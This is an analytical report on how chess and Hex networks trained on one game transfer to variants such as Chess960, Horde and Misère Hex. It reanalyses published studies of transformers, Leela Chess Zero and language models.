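The effect of a rule change varies by opening, most clearly in the Dutch and the Chigorin. Averaged over all openings at one second a move, White scores almost the same without castling (53.3%) as with stalemate as a win (53.0%). But the stalemate rule weakens the Dutch and not the Chigorin, while the castling ban weakens the Chigorin and not the Dutch. A transferred network that kept playing the Dutch would do worse under the stalemate rule, but apparently not under the castling ban.

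A bad opening may do less harm when there is more time to think. Most preliminary King's Gambit games at longer thinking times still ended in draws, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the opening is probably playable at a very high level.

Forcing an opening and then letting a retrained agent play both sides is a good way to estimate how much an opening habit hurts results, because the standard agent's general weakness in unfamiliar positions can't distort the estimate. But the standard agent doesn't habitually play these four openings. The Berlin would have been a better choice for no-castling chess, since the standard agent strongly prefers it. The researchers generated 200 slower games per variant from a range of major openings, which Kramnik used for his assessments, but they don't report the scores by opening.

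## Search-free transformers trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960

Tomašev and colleagues did not train an AlphaZero agent for Chess960, so there is no retrained agent for comparison. The available tests give shuffled starting positions to transformers trained on standard chess. The pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins, but the reasons for many opening moves have changed. In standard chess, 1. e4 opens diagonals for the bishop on f1 and the queen on d1. If a knight starts on f1 and a rook on d1, the move doesn't open a line for either piece.

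### A pair of ratings from 2024

Ruoss and colleagues ran an early test of this kind as a side experiment in their work distilling Stockfish 16. Playing against bots on Lichess, the smallest of their three main models, with 9 million parameters, reached a rating of 2054 in blitz and 1539 in Chess960.

The model estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so illegal moves can't explain its lower Chess960 rating. If both ratings came from the same pool of players, a gap of 515 points would mean that the weaker player could expect to score about 5% against the stronger. But Lichess rates blitz and Chess960 separately, and the bots that accept Chess960 games may be stronger or weaker than those that play blitz. The model very likely plays Chess960 worse than standard chess, but 515 points is not a reliable measure of how much worse. The two ratings also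 don't show whether it goes wrong in the opening or later.

### A larger model, trained to copy Stockfish's best move

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (October 2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 525,388,668 positions from human games on Lichess. The positions come from a dataset built by Ruoss and colleagues, and each is labelled with the move that Stockfish 16 rated best. The model receives a position as a FEN, gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one. It identifies a move only by its start and end squares, plus the new piece if a pawn promotes. It has no value network, does no search and has no list of legal moves to choose from.

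Training a model to copy the best move is called behavioral cloning. Each label gives the best move but not how much worse the others are, so the model gets no direct information about how much the choice mattered. Behavioral cloning also tends to produce weaker players. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small models on the same 1 million games, the one that copied best moves was about 490 Elo weaker than the one that learned the value of every move. With equal numbers of training examples, the gap was still about 250 Elo.

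The 2025 model is therefore much weaker than the 270-million-parameter model of Ruoss and colleagues, which was rated 2299 against bots. Both trained for 10 million steps, but the 2025 model used 256 examples per step instead of 4,096, so it trained on a sixteenth as many in total. A stronger network might adapt better to Chess960, or it might adapt worse because it had learned standard openings more firmly. The study tests only one model, so it can't show which is true.

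Mészáros and colleagues removed the 0.43% of training positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as boards with three white queens, so they could also test the model on such positions. The remaining data came entirely from standard games and contained no shuffled starting positions. They then gave the model all 959 Chess960 starting positions other than the standard one, with White to move, and compared its moves with those of Stockfish 17 searching 20 half-moves deep.

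### Legal moves and agreement with Stockfish

The table shows how often the model chose a legal move and how often its choice was among Stockfish's best one, three, five or ten moves. In the unrestricted shuffles, the king need not start between the rooks and the bishops may share a colour. The last row covers artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king.

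| Positions | Legal | Best move | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard games | 100% | 56.30% | 79.48% | 86.62% | 94.24% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.45% | 22.73% | 52.24% | 66.42% | 88.80% |
| Unrestricted shuffles | 97.00% | 22.80% | 49.90% | 66.00% | 84.60% |
| Extra knights and rooks | 90.20% | 2.00% | 3.70% | 6.30% | 13.80% |

The model mostly follows the rules for moving pieces, even on boards unlike anything in its training data. In Chess960, it chose a legal move in 925 of the 959 starting positions. Mészáros and colleagues don't list the other 34 moves. Some could be carried over from standard chess, where moving from g1 to f3 is very common early in the game. That move is illegal if a bishop or rook starts on g1. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the version of the study for the machine-learning conference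 ICML 2026, again reports that the model consistently finds legal moves in new configurations.

Part of the fall from 56.30% to 22.73% in agreement with Stockfish's first choice is unrelated to the shuffled pieces. Positions from the middle of a game often have one clearly best move, while a starting position has several good ones. Even Stockfish 17 chose the move that Stockfish 16 had rated best only 63% of the time in a sample of 100 positions from standard games. The two versions would probably agree less often on first moves, but the study doesn't measure their agreement in Chess960.

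The top-ten figure of 88.80% overstates the model's skill. White has about 20 legal first moves, so a random choice would be in the top ten about half the time. A player who always pushed a pawn two squares might do much better without looking at the back rank, since such a push is Stockfish's first choice in 848 of the 959 positions. The top-three figure of 52.24% is more impressive, because random legal moves would reach only about 15%.

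The results barely change when the shuffles ignore the Chess960 rules for kings and bishops, so the low agreement seems to have little to do with the conditions that make castling possible in Chess960.

### The same first moves in most arrangements

The model's actual first moves are the best evidence of a habit from standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues published the counts:

| First move | Transformer | Stockfish 17 |
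|---|---|---|
| d4 | 360 | 150 |
| e4 | 70 | 148 |
| c4 | 335 | 117 |
| f4 | 44 | 124 |
| b4 | 7 | 89 |
| g4 | 1 | 79 |
| a4 | 8 | 80 |
| h4 | 4 | 61 |
| One-square pawn moves | 22 | 85 |
| Knight moves | 74 | 26 |
| Illegal moves | 34 | 0 |

The model opens with d4 or c4 in 695 of the 959 positions. Stockfish prefers one of these moves in only 267, so at least 428 of the model's choices differ from Stockfish's. The study does not report the figure of 428 or the other figures derived from the counts below, which are this report's own calculations.

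The model's choices vary much less across the starting positions than Stockfish's do. With all knight moves grouped together and illegal moves excluded, the entropy of the choices is 1.50 nats for the model and 2.37 for Stockfish. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of moves, a measure of variety, which is about 4.5 for the model and 10.7 for Stockfish.

Taking space in the centre might be a good reason to play d4 and c4 often, whatever pieces are behind them, but it doesn't explain why the model so rarely plays e4 and f4. Chess960 arrangements come in mirror-image pairs, because reversing the back rank of one permitted arrangement gives another. A reason to play d4 in one arrangement is therefore usually a reason to play e4 in its mirror image, and the same goes for c4 and f4, b4 and g4, and a4 and h4. Castling makes the symmetry slightly inexact, because the king and rook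 finish on the same squares in both arrangements.

A player who responded only to the arrangement should therefore choose the two moves in each pair about equally often. Stockfish comes close, with 150 d4s against 148 e4s and 117 c4s against 124 f4s. The transformer plays d4 five times as often as e4, and c4 nearly eight times as often as f4. Overall, 85% of its pawn moves are on the a- to d-files, compared with 51% of Stockfish's. This preference must come mainly from training on standard chess, because any advantage the shuffled pieces give one side of the board goes to the other side in the mirror-image arrangement.

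In the standard arrangement, the queen on d1 protects a pawn that advances to d4, while a pawn on e4 is initially unprotected. If the king and queen swap places, the queen protects e4 instead. A network that chose between these moves based on the queen's position would then switch from the d-pawn to the e-pawn, but one that had learned to favor the d-pawn regardless would not.

The preference probably comes from early positions other than the standard starting position. Repetition of the starting position can't explain it, because Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their dataset and Mészáros and colleagues went through the data 4.87 times, so the model saw that position only about five times. Many human games begin with 1. e4, after which d4 and c4 can still be White's best move but e4 can't. This could make d4 and c4 more common labels than e4 without the network ever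 comparing them. The FEN also includes the move number, which may prompt the model to choose typical early moves however the pieces are arranged. Changing the number while leaving the pieces where they are would test this.

The model also seldom moves the pawns near the edge. This may matter when a bishop starts in a corner, because a bishop on a1 can't move until the b-pawn does, and a bishop on h1 has to wait for the g-pawn. At least one of White's bishops starts in a corner in 420 of the 960 arrangements, but never in standard chess. Stockfish moves the b- or g-pawn first in 208 positions, while the model does so in just 10, so the model leaves a cornered bishop shut in on the first move in at least 410 positions. This isn't necessarily wrong, since the bishop can come out later. The published counts also don't show in which arrangements Stockfish made its 208 pawn moves.

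### Signs of partial adaptation

These counts alone could come from a player who ignores the back rank and picks d4, c4 and the other moves at random in the model's proportions. Such a player would choose d4 in 360/959 of the positions, and Stockfish would agree in 150/959 of those cases. The two would therefore both choose d4 about 5.9% of the time. Adding the same product for every other move gives an overall agreement of

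Σ (mᵢ/959)(sᵢ/959) ≈ 12%

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the numbers of times the model and Stockfish choose move i. This counts any two knight moves as the same, which raises the result by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The model agrees with Stockfish in 218 positions (22.73%), whereas the blind player would agree in about 118, give or take 10. The model therefore adapts in part, playing its most common moves more often in the arrangements where Stockfish also chooses them.

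A player who always opened with 1. d4 would agree with Stockfish in 150 positions (15.6%), only 68 fewer than the model. A player who used each move as often as the model does, but always in the most suitable positions, could agree with Stockfish at most 47% of the time. The model's agreement rate is about 30% of the way from the blind player's rate to that limit.

The counts don't measure how much worse each habitual move is than the best one. A first move that Stockfish ranks fifth might be only slightly less accurate than the top-ranked move, or it might lose a pawn. In standard chess, White's pieces protect all eight pawns at the start, but in some Chess960 arrangements one or more pawns are unprotected, so a routine opening move could be a real mistake. In many other arrangements, d4 and c4 may be almost as good as any other move.

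Mészáros and colleagues' counts show a strong preference carried over from standard chess, at least compared with Stockfish, but they don't show that this preference loses games. They don't report Stockfish's evaluations before and after each of the model's first moves, which would directly estimate how much those moves weaken its position. Nor do they report a test in which the same players continue two sets of games from the same starting arrangements, one set beginning with the model's first move and the other with Stockfish's.

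### Full games against weakened versions of Stockfish

Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play complete games. Its opponents were five versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20, which play below full strength because the program adds noise to its search. Every pair of players met in 100 games of each variant, with these overall scores:

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
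|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 75% | 79% |
| Stockfish level 3 | 64% | 71% |
| Transformer | 61% | 36% |
| Stockfish level 2 | 46% | 52% |
| Stockfish level 1 | 34% | 39% |
| Stockfish level 0 | 19% | 23% |

The model fell from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960, and its score dropped from 61% to 36% over 500 games. Its rating relative to the average player in each tournament fell from +88 to −110 (±26 for each). The drop in score is far too large to be chance, and the opponents were the same in both variants, so this is better evidence than a pair of Lichess ratings.

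The model's opening moves can't be the cause, however, because it didn't choose them. To vary the games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides from each Chess960 start. The standard games began from well-known openings in a reference encyclopaedia. The model therefore took over too late for its preference for d4 and c4 to hurt it, and its problems came in later positions that arose from unfamiliar starting arrangements.

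The different starting points probably made the contrast larger. Positions from well-known openings resemble those in the human games used to train the model, and some may have appeared in those games exactly. The Chess960 games started from new positions produced by Stockfish. A third set of games, starting after ten Stockfish moves from the standard arrangement, would help separate the effect of shuffled pieces from that of leaving known openings.

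Illegal moves may also have played a part. In the tournament games, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. The difference looks tiny but adds up over a game. If the model makes 40 moves and each has the same chance of being illegal, at least one illegal move occurs in

1 − 0.9992⁴⁰ ≈ 3%

of standard games, but in

1 − 0.9936⁴⁰ ≈ 23%

of Chess960 games. The study doesn't explain what happened after an illegal move. If it lost the game at once, illegal moves could account for about a third of the 25-point drop. A program that removed illegal moves from the model's choices would have avoided this problem without making its judgement any better.

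Castling could be another difficulty. In the training data, a castling king always started on e1 or e8. If the king starts on b1 in Chess960, the model has to castle with a move such as b1 to g1, which never meant castling in training. The king and both rooks start on their usual squares in only 18 of the 960 arrangements. The model may therefore miss chances to castle that a standard-trained network with a proper move generator would find. It isn't known how often the model castled, and in some games Stockfish may already have castled for it.

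A general weakness in unfamiliar positions therefore explains the tournament result at least as well as a specific bad habit does. Mészáros and colleagues say the model adapts its strategy in a basic but limited way. They also tested it in Horde, where one side has only pawns and the objective changes, and it did even worse.

### Why similar Lichess ratings don't show equal skill

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the same model plays Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess against Lichess opponents. Its rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard bullet, the fastest of Lichess's common time controls. They suggest that shuffling the pieces hurts human players too, because they also rely on patterns and memorized openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in both variants.

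This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ratings don't support it very well. The details show how different the games were:

| | Standard bullet | Standard blitz | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1493 ± 61 | 1571 ± 51 |
| Share of players rated below it | 48.5% | 51% | 42.9% |
| Games | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Opponents' average rating | 1572 | 1544 | 2041 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 13% | 57% |
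| Wins, draws and losses | 24%, 41%, 35% | 35%, 35%, 30% | 23%, 14%, 63% |
| Score | 44.5% | 52.5% | 30% |

Lichess calculates the ratings in separate pools, so a rating of 1571 in Chess960 doesn't represent the same strength as 1571 in bullet. The model ranks lower among Chess960 players than among bullet players even though its Chess960 rating is higher. Its opponents also differed, since most were bots in standard chess but humans played more than half of the Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control who played against the model.

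The Chess960 score of 30% is also hard to interpret. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score only about 6% against an opponent rated 2041. A 30% score against opponents all rated 2041 would suggest a rating of about 1894. The opponents' ratings probably varied widely around the 2041 average. If 40 were rated 1300 and 60 were rated 2535, for example, they would average 2041, and a player rated 1571 would expect to score about 33%. The spread of ratings isn't published, and the average alone isn't enough to judge how well the model did.

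Repetition may have lowered the model's standard rating. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the model sees only the current position and can't tell whether it has occurred before. Mészáros and colleagues note that opponents can therefore draw easily. The model drew 41% of its bullet games but only 14% of its Chess960 games. If it drew some bullet games from winning positions, its 1550 rating understates how well it chooses moves in standard chess. Ruoss and colleagues had the same problem and added a check to their bots that treats any move completing a repetition as a draw.

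### Language models and rearranged pieces

General-purpose language models are trained on text that includes chess, but not mainly to play it. Recent tests have used unusual positions, though not Chess960 starts. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used three sets of 500 positions. The first contained well-known openings, the second came from ten random moves by each side, and the third had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random. With little or no reasoning before the answer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the positions after random moves and 51.6% of the randomly placed positions. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's last figure falls to 54.3% when answers that reached a length limit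 before giving a move are excluded.

The same rules apply in all three sets, so a model that had fully learned them should make legal moves in each. The quality of the moves also fell. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With a moderate amount of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in the openings and 299, about the value of a knight or bishop, in the scattered positions. More reasoning helped in every set.

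These figures probably exaggerate how badly the same models would do in Chess960. Scattered pieces leave few normal pawn formations and create many immediate threats, so the positions may simply be harder. A Chess960 starting position has all its pawns in place and no pieces under attack. The set with random moves may be a closer comparison, since it begins from normal chess and keeps some of its structure. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary familiarity without also changing other features of a position. The newest model they tested dates from February 2026, so the results may not apply to later ones.

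The kind of training positions also seems to matter for small language models trained only on chess. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) tested models with 25 million parameters on checkmate puzzles. One trained on 54,681 positions from ordinary engine games chose legal moves in only 28.3% of the test positions, while one trained on more than 13 million positions from other puzzles did so in 98.5%. The difference in the amount of training data could explain much of this gap. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues, trained on over 500 million positions from ordinary games, chose legal moves in all 1,000 puzzles of the kind it had trained on. In another 1,000 puzzles, with positions that can arise only through promotion, 99.6% of its moves were legal.

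An older experiment comes closer to Chess960, and its design would help to identify habits from standard chess. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked language models to judge whether short openings were legal after the bishops and knights had swapped places, which gives one of the 960 Chess960 arrangements. Of the 400 openings, half were legal only from the standard start and half only from the swapped one. A model that understood the new arrangement would get them all right, one that guessed would get about half right, and one that kept judging by the standard arrangement would get them all wrong. The experimenters also asked where the bishops and knights now stood, to check that a model had understood the change before they tested whether it could use it.

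## The same transformer in Horde, where the objective changes

Chess960 shuffles the back rank but keeps the objective of standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues also tested their transformer, trained only on standard games, in Horde. In this variant, one side has no king, so the other wins by capturing all of that side's pieces.

### A board without a white king

White starts with 36 pawns and nothing else, while Black has the usual army. Capital letters are White's.

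```
8  r n b q k b n r
7  p p p p p p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . P P . . P P .
4  P P P P P P P P
3  P P P P P P P P
2  P P P P P P P P
1  P P P P P P P P
   a b c d e f g h
```

According to Lichess's rules page for *Horde*, White wins by checkmating Black's king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pawns, including any that have promoted. White's pawns on the first rank may advance two squares, like those on the second. Otherwise the pieces move as in standard chess.

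White still wins by checkmate, but it has no king to protect and can move only pawns until one promotes. A standard game never has a pawn on the first rank or more than eight pawns per side, so the model had never seen a position like White's.

Black's army starts on its usual squares and its king still needs protection, but White has no king to attack. The model learned by copying the moves of Stockfish, which plays for checkmate, and Black cannot win that way in Horde.

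The model's input, a FEN, doesn't reveal the new objective either. The only clue is the missing white king.

### Last place against weakened engines

In the tournament games, 95.96% of the model's moves were legal (97.18% as Black and 94.74% as White). At these rates, the model would make at least one illegal move in about 68% of 40-move games as Black and 88% as White, compared with 23% in Chess960. It isn't known whether an illegal move lost the game at once. If it did, illegal moves alone could account for most of the model's defeats, and we could learn little about its strategy from the results.

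Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it can't pursue Black's objective, so the opponents were five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with built-in support for variants. The model scored 15% over 500 games and finished last. The weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish scored 27%. The model had scored 36% in Chess960, but Fairy-Stockfish may not be as strong as Stockfish at the same level, so the drop is only a rough measure of the new objective's effect.

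On Lichess, the model's Horde rating was 1178 ± 68, which placed it above only 8.4% of players. It played 50 games, about three quarters of them against humans, and won 14%, drew 32% and lost 54%. Its overall score was 30%, twice its tournament score, but against different opponents.

### Counting the wins as Black

Mészáros and colleagues think the model adapted somewhat to the new objective. They say that as Black it learns that capturing pieces is advantageous, and that it even plays better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. They report that it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

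The second figure seems to be a mistake. Their table of results lists how many games each player won as White against each opponent, out of 50. The five engines, playing White, beat the transformer in

48 + 48 + 39 + 41 + 29 = 205

of 250 games. No tournament game ended in a draw, so the model won the other 45. Adding its 31 wins as White gives 76, which is therefore its total for both colours. This also fits the published score, since 76/500 = 15.2%. With 76 wins as Black alone, the score would have been 107/500 = 21.4%.

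The model won 18.0% of its games as Black and 12.4% as White. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is less than twice its standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Most of the difference comes from games against the weakest engine, which the model beat 21 times as Black and 11 times as White. Against the other four engines combined, it won 24 games as Black and 20 as White.

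Black also seems to be the easier side to play. Black won 877 of the tournament's 1,500 games (58.5%), and 613 of the 1,000 that didn't involve the transformer (61.3%). Any player should therefore do better as Black, whether or not it has adapted.

The table compares how much each player gained from playing Black. The last column is the player's odds of winning as Black (wins divided by losses) divided by its odds as White. This is fairer than comparing percentage points, because a player that wins nearly all or nearly none of its games has less room for its percentage to change.

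| Player | Wins as White | Wins as Black | Odds as Black ÷ odds as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish level 4 | 208 | 231 | 2.5 |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 3 | 167 | 211 | 2.7 |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 2 | 100 | 156 | 2.5 |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 1 | 77 | 141 | 2.9 |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 0 | 40 | 93 | 3.1 |
| Transformer | 31 | 45 | 1.6 |

The transformer gained the least from playing Black. If it had gained as much as the engines did, it would have won about 70 games as Black instead of 45. The shortfall is only about twice its standard error, so it isn't strong evidence that the model handled Black's objective especially badly. But the results don't show that it handled that objective well.

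### Capturing as a means and as an end

The model's weights were fixed, so it can't have learned anything from playing Horde. If it tends to capture as Black, that tendency came from standard chess.

In standard chess, extra material makes checkmate easier, so Stockfish usually takes a piece that it can win safely, and a network that copies Stockfish learns to do the same. In Horde, captures themselves bring Black closer to its objective. A policy that kept capturing as it did in standard chess would therefore play much like one that had adapted to White having no king, and we couldn't tell them apart even from a high score as Black.

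The study doesn't report how often the model captured. A useful measure would be the share of available captures the model makes, compared with Fairy-Stockfish's share in the same positions. A raw count wouldn't be enough, because anyone playing against 36 pawns gets many chances to take one.

Horde itself could provide a partial test, because Black needs to do more than collect free pawns. A player answering Kuphel on the Lichess forum advises Black to get a queen or rook behind the pawns as soon as possible, which often requires giving up a rook for two or three pawns. The same player thinks Black should generally be happy to trade a knight or bishop for two pawns.

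By the usual piece values, the rook sacrifice loses two or three pawns' worth of material and the other exchange loses one. A policy that judged captures by those values would tend to refuse both. The advice to make these sacrifices comes from one player, but Fairy-Stockfish could identify positions where they are correct. If the model took free pawns but consistently refused good sacrifices, it would probably still be valuing pieces as in standard chess.

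### A game in which losing everything wins

Antichess would separate the two explanations more clearly, because the habit of winning material works against its objective. A player wins by losing all their pieces, captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece.

Because captures are compulsory, a player's aim shows only in moves where the player has a choice. A player who has adapted should put pieces where the opponent must take them and choose captures that help to lose more pieces later. A player with the old habit would protect its pieces and capture the most valuable piece available.

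The hobby page *Rules of Anti Horde Chess* describes a variant that combines Horde with antichess. Black starts with the usual army against a mass of pawns and two rooks, but plays by antichess rules. Testing a network in both Horde and this variant would reverse Black's aim while keeping the starting positions fairly similar.

The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues always chooses the same move for the same FEN, so part of the result is predictable. If a position can occur in both standard chess and the variant, the model plays the same move in both, even if that move is excellent in one and terrible in the other. Poor results in antichess would confirm that its move choices are fixed, but the model isn't given the objective, so it has no basis for choosing differently. A fairer test would give it some training in the new game and measure whether its earlier training helps or hinders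 it.

### Hex with the winning condition reversed

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella et al., 2021) reports a test of this kind with the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and a player wins by connecting two opposite sides with a chain of stones. In Misère Hex, the player who makes that connection loses. Both games use the same board, stones and placement rules, so the same network can be used for either without changing its inputs or outputs.

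The researchers trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours on one version of the game. They played each network against a specialist, a network trained for 20 hours on the target game. Each pairing played 300 games under the target game's rules, with 800 search iterations per move for both sides. Afterwards, the transferred networks trained for another 20 hours on the target game and played the specialist again.

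These are the transferred networks' win rates on an 11×11 board, by the size of the board on which they first learned standard Hex:

| First trained on | Hex, no further training | Misère, no further training | Hex, 20 more hours | Misère, 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 14.67% | 0% | 81.33% | 56.67% |
| 9×9 | 56.33% | 0% | 73.00% | 93.67% |
| 11×11 | — | 0% | — | 98.33% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 0% | 40.00% | 57.33% |
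| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 44.67% | 3.33% |

The 9×9 network gives the clearest comparison. Without further training, it wins more than half its games against the specialist in standard Hex but loses every game of Misère on the same board. The 13×13 and 19×19 networks also lose every Misère game, but those results are less informative because these networks lose every game of standard Hex too, where the goal stays the same.

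Transfer in the other direction fails too. The network trained on Misère Hex won no games of standard Hex on any of the five board sizes. The specialist on the 19×19 board wasn't hard to beat, since even the 7×7 Hex network won 92% of games against it.

Search applied the correct rules in all these games, but that wasn't enough. An 11×11 board has 121 cells, so early in the game most simulated lines probably stopped long before either side connected. A network that had learned to treat connecting as winning then evaluated the positions where they stopped.

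Soemers and colleagues report only win rates, so it isn't certain that the transferred networks were still playing to connect their sides rather than playing aimlessly. Comparing the lengths of their lost games with those of an untrained network would help, because a network that was good at connecting its sides should lose Misère sooner.

After 20 hours of further training on Misère, the 11×11 Hex network goes from 0% to 98.33% against a specialist that trained on Misère for the same time, starting from random weights. Much of what the network had learned about Hex, presumably including how stones connect, must have been useful for the opposite goal. But the network had trained for 40 hours in total and the specialist for only 20, so 20 hours of Hex may be no better as preparation than another 20 hours of Misère.

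*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) suggests that a policy, a value function and learned features may differ in how well they transfer. This fits the Hex results fairly well, since the features seem to have been reusable, but the old policy and values were harmful until the network had retrained.

Earlier training continued to hurt the 19×19 network's performance. After 20 more hours, it won only 3.33% of its Misère games, compared with 44.67% in standard Hex on the same board, so the reversed goal seems to have hurt its performance more than the change of board size did.

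Soemers and colleagues also tried resetting the final layers before the policy and value outputs, hoping that a less biased policy would produce more useful self-play games early in the new training. The 19×19 network still won only 0.67%, while the 11×11 network won 93.00%. If the old goal held the 19×19 network back, it affected more than those final layers.

Results can vary a lot between training runs in these experiments. The researchers twice took a network trained on 7×7 Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal links count, and retrained it for standard 11×11 Hex. It won 15% of its games after one run and 56% after the other, although the network seems to have been the same size both times. The contrast between the 11×11 and 19×19 networks in Misère is more reliable, because it appeared both with and without the reset.

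*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the wider study, which covers 150 pairs of variants from nine board games. Some pairs change the winning condition without reversing it. In Broken Line, for example, a network trained to make diagonal lines of five scored 49.67% against a specialist when the goal was lines of six, without further training. This may not be evidence of nearly perfect transfer, because almost all the Broken Line results after further training are also very close to 50%. Most games may have been draws, or the same side may have won nearly every time. In either case, we could infer little from the score about how well the network adapted.

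## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in Chess960

In the Hex experiments, search with the correct rules couldn't compensate for a network that had learned the opposite goal. Search is much more likely to compensate for a network's errors in Chess960, where the goal stays the same. Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish both use search, and testers have run both in Chess960 for years.

Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish have move generators that rule out the illegal moves that hurt the search-free transformer's performance, and their search finds short tactics in any arrangement. If a Chess960 start leaves the b2 pawn unprotected, the program can see within a few moves that the opponent can take it. Search helps less with problems that develop slowly. A badly placed piece may cause no harm for 30 moves, and the program has to rely on the network's evaluation long before then.

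A network that misjudges a position can also make search slow to find simple moves. Leela Chess Zero's 2018 blog post on variants describes a position in which a white pawn attacks Black's queen. When the network received the last two half-moves as well as the current position, Leela moved the queen after searching two positions. With the current position alone, Leela's preferred move left the queen open to capture until it had searched about 250,000 positions, which took 36 seconds.

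The same post reports games from five altered starting positions. Leela played two games from each against Stockfish, Ethereal and Andscacs:

| Starting position | Leela's points from six games |
|---|---|
| White's pieces start one rank further forward | 4.5 |
| White has no f-pawn | 3 |
| White has seven knights and a king behind its pawns | 1 |
| Vertical Chess, in which both sides soon have extra queens | 1 |
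| Queens replace all the rooks | 0 |

Leela did reasonably well when the position still resembled normal chess. With three queens a side, it sometimes judged that it was ahead when it was a queen down for a bishop and close to being mated. The samples are tiny, the network is an early one, and the games started without any earlier positions as input, which probably made the results worse. The games still suggest that search can compensate for small errors in the network's evaluations, but not for evaluations that no longer make sense. Chess960 keeps the usual pieces and pawns, so one would expect only a modest loss of strength.

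### Leela's castling inputs

Leela Chess Zero's documentation describes the network's input as 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers. The current position and the seven before it take up 13 planes each, or 104 in total. In each set of 13, six planes show where the player to move has each type of piece, six do the same for the opponent, and one indicates whether the position has occurred before. The other eight of the 112 planes hold other information, including castling rights.

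The code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, records castling rights in the standard format by filling a whole plane with ones for each right a player still has. The plane doesn't mark the rook's square. This isn't necessary in standard chess, where kingside castling, for example, always uses the rook from h1 or h8.

In Chess960, Leela's input can lack information the network needs about which rook may castle. Suppose White's king starts on d1 with rooks on a1 and f1, and the a1 rook later moves to h1 via a3 and h3. White can still castle kingside, but only with the f1 rook. If the rooks had instead started on a1 and h1 and the a1 rook had moved to f1, the placement would be the same, but only the h1 rook could castle. Once the rook moves are more than seven half-moves in the past, Leela's input can be identical in both cases.

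Positions with two rooks on the same side of an unmoved king are fairly rare. A more common problem is that the network has only learned what the kingside castling plane means for a king on e1 and a rook on h1. If the king is on b1 and the only rook to its right is on c1, the input is unambiguous, but standard training doesn't connect the plane with that rook or with a king that can jump to g1. Search can try castling and evaluate the result. The missing knowledge probably matters most earlier, when the network has to estimate the safety of a king that won't castle for another ten moves.

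The Leela developer Tilps called the network "clueless" about Chess960 castling, for example about which of the opponent's rooks could still castle. A participant quotes the remark in a forum discussion that began with Nay Lin Tun's *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!* (2020).

Version 0.25 of Leela's program, from April 2020, supports an input format that can record Chess960 castling, according to another forum discussion, *Lc0 soon to support chess960* (2020). A plane has 64 entries, enough to mark the square of the rook that may castle. The new format alone doesn't help an existing network, which was trained on the old one.

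### How much strength Leela loses

The two available estimates come from forum posts, and neither includes game results. In the discussion that Nay Lin Tun started, Laskos estimated that older networks lost more than 50 Elo in Chess960 compared with standard chess. A tester in *Lc0 soon to support chess960* guessed that a network trained on Chess960 could gain 100 to 150 Elo, although Allie, an engine that can use Leela's networks, had already done "amazingly well" with a standard one.

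The same tester expected the benefit to come early in the game, since Chess960 positions eventually look much like standard ones. The search-free transformer's results only partly fit that expectation, because it still played much worse after Stockfish had made the first ten moves for both sides. Search may help Leela recover sooner.

Alayan Feh gave a more specific reason to think Leela was underperforming. Leela drew all six of its games against Ethereal in one stage of a 2020 Chess960 tournament, although it was rated about 200 Elo higher in standard chess on a separate list. A lead of 200 Elo means an expected score of 76%. If Leela never lost, it would have to win about 52% of the games to score that much, and six draws in a row would have only about a 1% chance (0.48⁶ ≈ 0.012). But the tournament ran under different conditions from the rating list, stronger play usually produces more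 draws, and Feh picked this opponent after seeing the results.

Leela's developers trained a network on Chess960, but the results are weak evidence of what such training can achieve. Karlson Pfannschmidt announced it in *Lc0 soon to support chess960* as network 712574 and described it as a very small run at an early stage. The tester who had guessed at 100 to 150 Elo tried it in Chess960 and found it "pretty weak" compared with Leela's level in standard chess. Another participant objected that the network had trained for only about a day. The tester then used network 591226 as a baseline for a future network with longer Chess960 training. No match between such a network and one trained on standard chess seems to have followed, so the guess remains untested.

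### Chess960 at TCEC

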